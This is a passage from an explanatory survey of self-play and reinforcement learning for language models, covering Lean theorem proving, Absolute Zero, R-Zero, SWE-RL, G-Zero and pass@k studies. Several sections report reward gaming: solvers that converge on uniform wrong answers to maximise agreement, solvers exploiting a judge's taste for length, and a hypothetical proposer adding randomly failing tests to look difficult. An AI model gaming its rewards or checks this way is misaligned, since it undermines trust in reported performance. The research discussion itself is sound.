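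There is also a theoretical case for optimism. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats mathematics as a network that links related theorems. It proves that if the network is well connected, even a proposer that moves at random between neighbouring theorems can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But this growth could come from artificial theorems, so the paper also proposes a method for choosing more diverse ones.

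Progress towards theorems that mathematicians would value is harder to measure. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a system that alternates between conjecturing and proving, and rediscovered a research-level theorem. The paper notes that the theorems it highlights were fairly natural to conjecture, and leaves deeper ones to future work.

### Research mathematics in 2026

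In 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Like the other best-known recent results, this one did not come from a system that searches for proofs in Lean. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without any tools, and three former Olympiad medallists graded them. OpenAI described it as a general reasoning model and credited advances in RL, but did not explain how it was trained.

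Ordinary-language proofs are harder to check at scale than formal ones. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Lean can help after a model has found an argument. OpenAI later announced ten results by its model Astra on open problems in mathematics and computer science. The model found the arguments first and then translated them into Lean, according to the announcement as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that the company's staff helped with the manuscripts and the Lean versions.

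A much larger release followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. These numbers don't give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

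Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. People have to check the rest by reading them. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. For the formalised results, specialists still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the original problem and that the result is new.

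If even a modest share of the results hold up, they are strong evidence that a model can go beyond the proofs in its training text, but much weaker evidence about how it learned to do so. International Business Times notes that OpenAI has disclosed neither the model's name nor its prompts. It is also unclear how much human mathematics the model learned from, whether it trained on Lean proofs or on problems it set itself, and what judged its ordinary-language proofs during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* repeats an earlier OpenAI claim that an internal model solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", but the claim doesn't describe what the training involved.

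### What still comes from human text

Formal proof most clearly replaces one of the four uses of human text, which is to provide the standard for judging answers. Lean can check a proof that no person has read, even when no answer key exists.

The tasks still depend partly on people. AlphaProof was trained on translations of a million human-written problems. The Self-play Theorem Prover and the system built by Bailey and colleagues generate new theorems, but use human ones as starting points or targets. Judging whether a new theorem is worth training on also involves people. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after reading many generated theorems and noting their flaws, and the Guide is a pretrained model.

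All three systems also get their starting policy and most of their mathematical knowledge from human text and proofs. Minimo doesn't use human text for any of the four, apart from the axioms its designers supplied, but it has only reached short proofs of elementary theorems. AlphaGeometry's training data is similarly independent of human text and led to much stronger results, though only in geometry, where people had already built a solver that could generate the theorems.

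## Language models that set their own problems

Running a program shows what it outputs, much as Lean checks whether a proof is valid. Programs also cover a wider range of tasks than theorems, since a few lines of code can sort a list of names, find a route through a maze or calculate the area of a triangle. Some research groups have therefore let language models write their own programming exercises, with a code interpreter as the verifier. Others have tried to do without the interpreter. Many of these groups describe their method as training on "zero data".

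### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, this program returns the second-largest number in a list:

```
def f(x):
    return sorted(x)[-2]
```

The input [4, 9, 7] gives the output 7. A program, an input and an output can make three kinds of task:

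- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Any such input counts, so [7, 8] is as good as [4, 9, 7].
- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests it on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

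A task enters training only if its program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. The last check is meant to remove programs with random outputs, which have no single right answer, though a program that simulates a coin toss would still pass half the time. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer's prompt included a few of its own earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

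The solver attempts each task several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and 0 when s is 0 or 1.

Bailey and colleagues later used the same 1 − s for theorems, multiplied by their Guide's score.

The test problems came from three programming collections and six maths collections. The two main starting models were 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen family, one specialised in code.

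| Starting model | Code score | Maths score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |

The coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, but the two started from different base models. The comparison model started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 57,000 curated maths problems. It scored 48.6, while Absolute Zero scored 46.8 from the same base. The self-generated problems were therefore nearly as useful for training as a good human-written collection, but not clearly a substitute for it.

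### Letting the solver vote on the answer

Most questions don't come with a program that outputs the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the interpreter with the solver's own answers. The proposer and solver start as separate copies of the same base model. The proposer writes a maths question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If six of the ten answers are 12, the solver then earns a reward whenever it answers 12.

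Here s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, and the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|s − 0.5|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The two formulas reward very different problems:

| s | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver rarely gets right, whereas R-Zero gives it to questions that split the solver's answers evenly. Huang and colleagues justify R-Zero's choice with the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1. This variance is s(1 − s), where s is the solver's probability of answering correctly, and it sets a lower limit on how far the solver is from the best possible policy. It peaks at 0.25 when s = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when s is 0.1 or 0.9.

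However, s measures success in Absolute Zero and only agreement in R-Zero. In R-Zero, a solver that gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten has an s of 0.9. The R-Zero formula also gives little reward for questions on which nearly all the answers agree, so it draws the proposer towards questions where the vote is less reliable. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), on models that learn to use image tools, objects that this reward measures only how confused the solver is. A confusing question may teach the solver nothing about using the tools.

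Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven maths tests and from 26.3 to 31.2 on three tests of general reasoning. (The paper's abstract gives gains of 6.49 and 7.54 points, which don't match its results tables.) Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 53.7 in maths, while two models derived from Meta's Llama gained only two to three points. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on human-labelled data instead gave an average maths score of 50.6, slightly higher than with R-Zero.

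Meanwhile, the solver's votes became less accurate. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the majority answers with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The share that matched fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. In a separate check with Google's Gemini, it fell from 71% in the first round to 49% in the third and 42% in the fourth. Neither model is a perfect judge, but both checks show a decline. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 72% to 61%, for VisPlay, a system that generates and answers its own questions about images.

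R-Zero's maths score rose until the third round and dropped in the fourth. Wrong labels can't fully explain the drop. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached its best score with only 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that model collapse also contributes. When they used a single model for both roles, its labels were less accurate from the start and its score peaked after one round.

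### Bugs in real software

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, set up the loop inside existing software projects. They started from a 32-billion-parameter coding model by Meta, before its RL stage. One model both inserts bugs and repairs them:

1. The model explores a project's code, finds its tests and works out how to run them.
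2. It breaks the code, for example by deleting part of it or undoing an old change. It then removes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug.
3. Programs check that the chosen tests passed before the change and that enough of them now fail. They also restore each altered file on its own, to confirm that every one contributes to the bug.
4. In its other role, the model receives the broken code and the missing tests, which tell it what the code should do. The system deletes the project's history first, since that would give away the answer.
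5. After the repair, the system puts back the original test files and runs them. The solver earns a reward only if all the tests pass.

Failed repairs can become new bugs, which look more like the mistakes programmers make than a missing block of code does.

The proposer earns −1 if its bug fails the checks, −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise. For valid bugs, this is the Absolute Zero reward stretched and shifted. It seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible to fix, but the system has to estimate s from only eight attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the expected Absolute Zero reward is

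(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

At p = 0.1, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time and the proposer then gets nothing, which lowers its expected reward from 0.9 to 0.47. The expected reward is 0.50 at p = 0.5 and highest at about p = 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target for their own reward at around 0.2. The proposer therefore gets the most reward from problems that the solver gets right once in every four or five attempts.

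Self-play raised the model's success rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model also scored higher than one trained by ordinary RL on the same projects, with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is around 2 points, so a small lead at any single point in training could be due to chance. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, whereas the model had practised only on bugs specified by tests.

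The results depended on how the model made the bugs. When it was simply told to insert a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Deleting larger pieces of code worked better, and combining this with old changes from the project's history worked best. Training only on bugs from an earlier run was worse than having the model keep making new ones.

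By contrast, removing the solve rate from the proposer's reward made almost no difference. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver in Absolute Zero, the plain Qwen model still scored 45.4, achieving about four-fifths of the full gain. Much of the benefit in both systems seems to come from a steady supply of valid, varied tasks, and little from the exact reward formula. R-Zero depended more on training the proposer, since an untrained one produced only a third of the maths gain on the 4-billion-parameter model.

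### Substitutes for a verifier

A Python program can't judge the quality of a condolence letter, and a majority vote doesn't help if all ten letters are different, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) argues that such a judge, like any learned verifier, limits the solver, and that the solver may learn to exploit the judge's tendency to favor long or neatly formatted answers.

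G-Zero, which shares its lead author with R-Zero, uses hints instead. The proposer writes a question and a hint, and the solver answers both with and without the hint. The proposer's reward depends on how much less probable the hint makes the solver's original answer:

δ = average of [log p(token | question) − log p(token | question, hint)],

where the average runs over the tokens of the answer written without the hint, and each probability also takes the preceding tokens into account. Suppose the question is why a loaf of bread didn't rise, and the solver blames the oven. The hint mentions that the yeast was ten years old. If the hint halves the probability of every token in the original answer, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. A hint that the solver didn't need would leave δ near zero.

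The solver then trains to prefer the answer it gave with the hint, even when it sees only the question. G-Zero uses the half of the answer pairs with the lower δ, because very large shifts can make training unstable. The reported gains include 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following open-ended instructions, and 5.21 points on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition.

But δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, and a false hint can change it as much as a true one. If the hint wrongly gives the flour as the cause, the solver learns to give that wrong explanation. The mathematical guarantee in *G-Zero* assumes that few of the pairs rank the worse answer higher, but nothing in the loop checks this assumption against the world.

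*J-Zero* (2026) keeps the judge but trains it together with the proposer and solver, so its ability isn't fixed. The training also uses predefined preference pairs, in which one answer is already marked as better. These pairs presumably anchor the judge's standard of quality, so any claim to have removed human judgement depends heavily on where they came from.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* treats a model's ability as its performance in a competitive game against itself, so success in the game replaces a correct answer. The method improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on tests of instruction-following, maths and coding. The game still needs a scoring method, and no rule can score a letter the way the rules of Go score a finished game. If the scoring favours polished nonsense, the model will produce more of it as it plays more games.

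### How the loop breaks down

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of the reward with that of the gate, the filter that determines which proposed tasks enter training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs, as in the deduction tasks of Absolute Zero. A strict gate admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The solver was rewarded either for matching the correct output or for agreement among its attempts, with an answer shared by k of n attempts earning k/n. Before this training, the model was right about 14% of the time.

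| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the strict gate | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 71% | under 1% |
| Agreement among answers | 67% | under 1% |

With the agreement reward and no gate, the model learned to give the same answer in every attempt. Full agreement earns the full reward whether or not the answer is right, and within about 200 steps the reward was close to its maximum while accuracy was close to zero. Checking answers against the correct output didn't prevent the collapse, because the training pool filled up with programs whose output could change from one run to the next, which made that output useless as a standard.

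Rewarding the proposer according to real program outputs made the agreement-trained solver collapse even faster. Pu and colleagues think this is because such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, which make it easiest for the solver to settle into giving a uniform answer.

They conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tried was enough without it. Their second experiment, however, used a tiny invented language where every valid expression has exactly one value. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy, and only the agreement-trained solvers collapsed. The explicit gate therefore matters most when a proposer can write ambiguous tasks, as it can in Python.

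Nor does the 67% show that a model can do without a verifier, because the gate itself runs the programs.

A leaky gate can cause damage that developers don't notice at first. When the gate let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, test accuracy hardly changed, but agreement and accuracy on the training tasks had already begun to diverge. Test accuracy was still 65% at a leak rate of 20%. At a leak rate of 40% it was 0.4%, although an average over a wider set of tests still looked normal. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that training on a fixed set of problems keeps helping as long as the verifier is better than chance, but in self-play, bad tasks also influence which tasks the proposer writes next, so errors can build up sooner.

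Repetition is a problem even when every answer is right. Late in the strictly gated training, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks entered the pool, mostly because the rest were no longer at a useful difficulty. Learning stopped once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks. In R-Zero, removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the average maths score by 3.3 points. That penalty compares only wording, so it can miss a familiar problem that has been reworded.

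Wei and colleagues describe another danger, a "tunnel-vision" proposer. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the proposer can hold the solve rate at the ideal level forever by adding digits as the solver improves. Both formulas above would reward this, yet the solver would practise only multiplication. A proposer that can write tests might even add one that fails at random 80% of the time, so that its problems always looked suitably difficult, whatever the solver did. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical, but they conclude that, although more self-play makes a Go program stronger, a proposer that becomes too good at earning its reward may leave the solver with nothing to learn. They recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

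In the 2026 position paper *Self-play only evolves when self-synthetic pipeline ensures learnable information gain*, Wei Liu and colleagues argue that self-play keeps improving a model only if the data it generates gives it new information it can learn. Ever longer multiplications and random tests don't provide this, however hard they are.

### Why human material comes back in

Wei and colleagues imagine a person who can learn only by typing commands into a Python interpreter. They argue that she could master every detail of the language but would never learn what programmers have put into real projects. Absolute Zero is similarly limited, because it can discover the consequences of Python's rules and build on what its base model knows, but has no other source of knowledge.

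SPICE, a 2025 system, bases its self-play on a collection of documents. A document about volcanoes, for example, can supply subjects that the proposer wouldn't have thought of and facts to check an answer against. According to Wei and colleagues, SPICE improved general reasoning more than methods without such material. *Dr. Zero* (2026) likewise attributes the poor results of earlier self-play on open-domain questions partly to a lack of diverse data. It trains agents that can search for information, so they can learn from sources outside the model without being given a set of questions and answers.

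Human examples can also keep the proposer from drifting. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, which adds a small amount of human supervision to a loop built on R-Zero's code. The solver's success rate dropped sharply whenever it received a new set of questions, so the proposer was still producing harder ones. But a purely self-contained loop has no examples of good questions except those it has already produced.

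R-Zero provides some evidence for mixing human and self-generated problems, though the differences are small. Training on both gave an average of 51.0 over its seven maths tests, compared with 50.6 for human problems alone and 49.9 for self-generated ones alone. Training on self-generated problems first and human-labelled ones afterwards worked better than mixing them.

### What "zero data" means

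*LongZero* (2026), which applies the idea to reasoning over long texts, still groups Absolute Zero and R-Zero under the label "reinforcement learning from zero data". In practice, the label means that developers provide no collection of problems and answers after pretraining. Every system here starts from a pretrained model, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had also been through post-training.

R-Zero's proposer has already learned from a vast amount of human text, although *R-Zero* describes the training data it generates as "from scratch". The proposer is instructed to write a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and to avoid textbook clichés. A model with random weights couldn't understand these instructions.

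The size of the gains also depends on the starting model. Absolute Zero raised the overall score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coder model by 5.7 points and that of a 14-billion-parameter one by over 13. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, despite being larger than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. These results fit the view that self-play builds on abilities the model already has, but they don't separate the effect of pretraining data from the effects of model size or design.

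Knowledge and the starting policy, two of the four uses of human text, therefore remain in all these systems. The systems differ in where they get their tasks and their standard for judging answers:

| System | Tasks | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model writes them | Python's output |
| R-Zero | The model writes them | The solver's most common answer |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The model puts bugs into existing software | The project's original tests |
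| G-Zero | The model writes them | The solver's answer after a hint |
| J-Zero | The model writes them | A judge trained with preference pairs |

Absolute Zero depends least on human text to judge answers, because Python's output doesn't depend on what anyone has written about a problem. R-Zero and G-Zero don't use an answer key, but their standard for judging answers still comes from a model that learned from human writing. In Self-play SWE-RL, programmers supplied both the working code and the tests that determine whether a repair succeeds.

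## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model, and what it costs

Premise 3 is that training on self-generated data adds new ability to a model. Most of the language models above scored higher after self-play, but a higher average doesn't prove that a model can do anything new. A student's marks on equations can rise by the same amount whether she learns to choose correctly between two methods she already knows or finds a new one.

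DeepSeek-R1-Zero made the question of what RL adds to a pretrained language model a central one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying RL directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions, using rewards simple enough for a program to compute. The trained model reviewed and corrected its own reasoning, and many researchers took this as a sign that RL could teach language models new strategies, as it had for AlphaGo Zero. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights, R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from human text, which includes many examples of people checking their work and changing their minds.

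### Measuring what a model can do at all

Researchers try to separate new ability from better reliability with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and its score on a test is the average over all the problems. Suppose a base model solves every problem on a test 2% of the time. After RL, it solves 60% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest.

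| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 46 | 61% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. But given enough attempts, the base model can solve almost every problem, including the 40% that the trained model can no longer solve. RL has made this model reliable on some problems without enabling it to solve any new ones. If the model had learned a new method through RL, it should also solve problems that the base model cannot solve in any number of attempts.

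Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossing in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with RL-trained versions on six maths tests, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on maths problems with pictures. The RL versions did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

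The base model could also solve nearly every 2024 AIME problem that the RL model solved. In a check of only two problems, the base model assigned the RL model's solutions about the same probability as the more likely of its own solutions.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by *distillation*, which means learning from the output of a stronger model. The distilled model beat its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect a wider range of solutions when there is one. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and with each of them the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

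### Lucky guesses and unlucky failures

When a model makes many attempts at a problem, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get the right answer at least once on 23% of problems in 256 attempts, and on 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model did so for five of six such problems, excluding one unclear case, and the RL model for four of six.

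These are small samples. The curves also crossed on programming tests, which give stronger evidence because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

Failures can also mislead, because a problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of going unsolved in 1,024. A language model also gives practically every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof, as would a program that picks tokens at random. No experiment can therefore show that a solution was strictly impossible for the base model. It is more useful to ask whether RL makes it practical to find solutions that would previously have taken far too many attempts.

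### Why training loses solutions

During training, a model typically makes only 8 or 16 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds 2% of the time, there is an 85% chance that the first eight attempts all fail, leaving no success to reinforce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@k to such borderline problems. Training can make the model settle on a common wrong approach before it has tried the rare right one.

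Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion that RL adds nothing new. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps making the model's solutions less varied. Most training updates are of this kind, so pass@256 can fall overall even if the model has learned to solve some new problems.

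Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model for 20 passes over the same set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance explains some of these changes, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

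In a more convincing second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. With no successes to reinforce, the training could only make failed attempts less probable, which left more probability for other approaches.

### Longer training

Another reply is that most RL runs have been too short. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that longer training let the model solve some problems that the base model had missed even with extensive sampling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProRL's gains as largest where the base model rarely succeeded, and reports broadly similar results of its own.

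In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems. On most maths tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. After similar training, Google's Gemma model also improved its pass@1024 on BoxNet, but its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the change on one programming test. Whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends on the model, the training problems and the test.

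Cheng and colleagues also sorted each model's answers by method, taking 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The base model used an average of 3.24 methods per question, and the RL model used 2.66. However, 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL model's 16 used a faster binary search.

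These methods may not be new to the model. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of 16 answers. The model had also surely seen binary search, a standard technique, in human code. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that RL can raise pass@k just by making rare strategies more common. ProRL's design can't rule this out either, because nobody can search all the answers the base model could give.

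### Combining known skills

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by teaching a model skills they invented. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) used functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, f turns "stop" into "pots" and g turns "pots" into "potss". The model first learned to apply each function separately. RL on combinations of two functions then taught it to handle combinations it had never seen, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

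However, the training problems had to involve combinations. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues explain that RL on the separate functions improved the model at each of them but didn't teach it to combine them. They also argue that RL seems only to rerank existing answers when the base model already does well on the test, because there is little room for new ones.

Later experiments also found that the choice of training problems matters. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate maths skills often raised accuracy on them to over 69%, but brought no improvement on problems combining greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on separate skills may not be enough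 for tasks that combine them, although training on the combined tasks also helps with the separate skills.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary maths problems by joining them in pairs, so that the answer to one became an input to the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of problems with three linked parts, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

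Some combinations of skills remain harder than others. In Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers. After RL, they could handle more numbers than they had trained on, as well as unfamiliar arrangements of the calculation. They learned to split a calculation into two parts of similar size before they learned long chains in which one part contained nearly all the steps, and some of those chains remained difficult.

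RL can also fail to get started. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested combinations of four string functions. Direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy even after 80 million tokens. After a short period of supervised training on combinations, the model reached about 40%, and RL then raised this to about 50%. Together, the two stages used half as many tokens as direct RL. The multiplication model that started from random digits had the same problem.

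### Controlling what pretraining contained

The clearest experiments control all of the model's training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every step were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

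On problems of the same length as those in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When the RL problems were slightly longer, with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42%. The base model could occasionally solve the slightly longer problems, so RL had some correct solutions to reinforce. This may reconcile the earlier findings, since Yue and colleagues used the kinds of maths and programming problems that pretraining covers well.

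Zhang and colleagues then changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, while keeping the arithmetic the same. RL failed to transfer the skill when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded at 1%. Those pretraining examples had only two operations each, yet after RL the model improved even on 20-operation problems in that setting. A small amount of pretraining data from the new setting can therefore be enough, but RL could not replace it.

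Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) looked directly for new methods in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on the rules of an invented symbol system, where one rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". They then used RL to reward the model for reducing a long string to the right symbol. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens available, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, it could go straight from "bae" to "a" without writing "bc" in between.

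The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at applying single rules, and valid shortcuts overtook these only thousands of training steps later. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts, so the model was not just repeating stored ones, although each shortcut stood for a sequence or combination of rules it already knew.

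In this experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO, the RL method, with expert iteration, which improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and expert iteration trains the model to copy that step along with the rest. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes steps that are common in failures less likely.

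Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Select and Improve*. They taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the first step, backwards from the result, or either way at random. Forward reasoning suits a question such as "start with 7, add 3, multiply by 4", while backward reasoning suits one that gives the result and asks for the starting number. RL on longer puzzles brought the version taught both methods to at least 95% accuracy, mostly because it learned which method to use for which puzzle. The versions taught only one method levelled off at around 60% and 50%. Neither learned the other method, even though half of the training puzzles called for it.

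The difference between the two studies may come from how far each new method is from what the model already does. A shortcut combines rules that the model already applies one after the other, while backward reasoning organises the whole solution differently.

Reinforcement learning can make new problems solvable in practice by making a model more reliable at steps it can already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 60-step solution about once in 650,000 attempts, which a pass@1024 test would probably miss. If training raises the rate to 98% per step, the model succeeds 30% of the time.

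RL may change a model's internals less than the model's results suggest. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL improved performance by changing which outputs the model tends to produce, and did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

The experiments therefore support a limited form of premise 3. RL can turn steps the model already knows into longer or more compact solutions that the base model would almost never produce. There is much less evidence that it can supply a missing basic skill or an unfamiliar way of organising a solution, at least at the scale that researchers outside the leading companies can study.

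### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance improves as a developer spends more on RL. For a fixed model and set of training problems, they fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the average success rate after C units of computing and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the *ceiling*, the success rate that the curve approaches with unlimited computing. C_mid is the *midpoint*, the amount of computing that delivers half of the total possible gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises.

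Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, the midpoint is 2,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) and B is 1. The model reaches 40% after 2,000 hours, 50% after 6,000 and 56% after 18,000. Getting from 56% to 58% takes 20,000 more hours, ten times as many as the first 20 points took.

The study by Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours. In their longest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Some technical choices changed the ceiling. For instance, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Others, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling, so a method that led early on could end up behind.

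The ceiling applies to one model, one training set and test problems from the same collection, not to RL in general. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which has since added these results, a larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL computing. The curve tracks average success, so it can't show whether RL was adding new solutions or making old ones more reliable.

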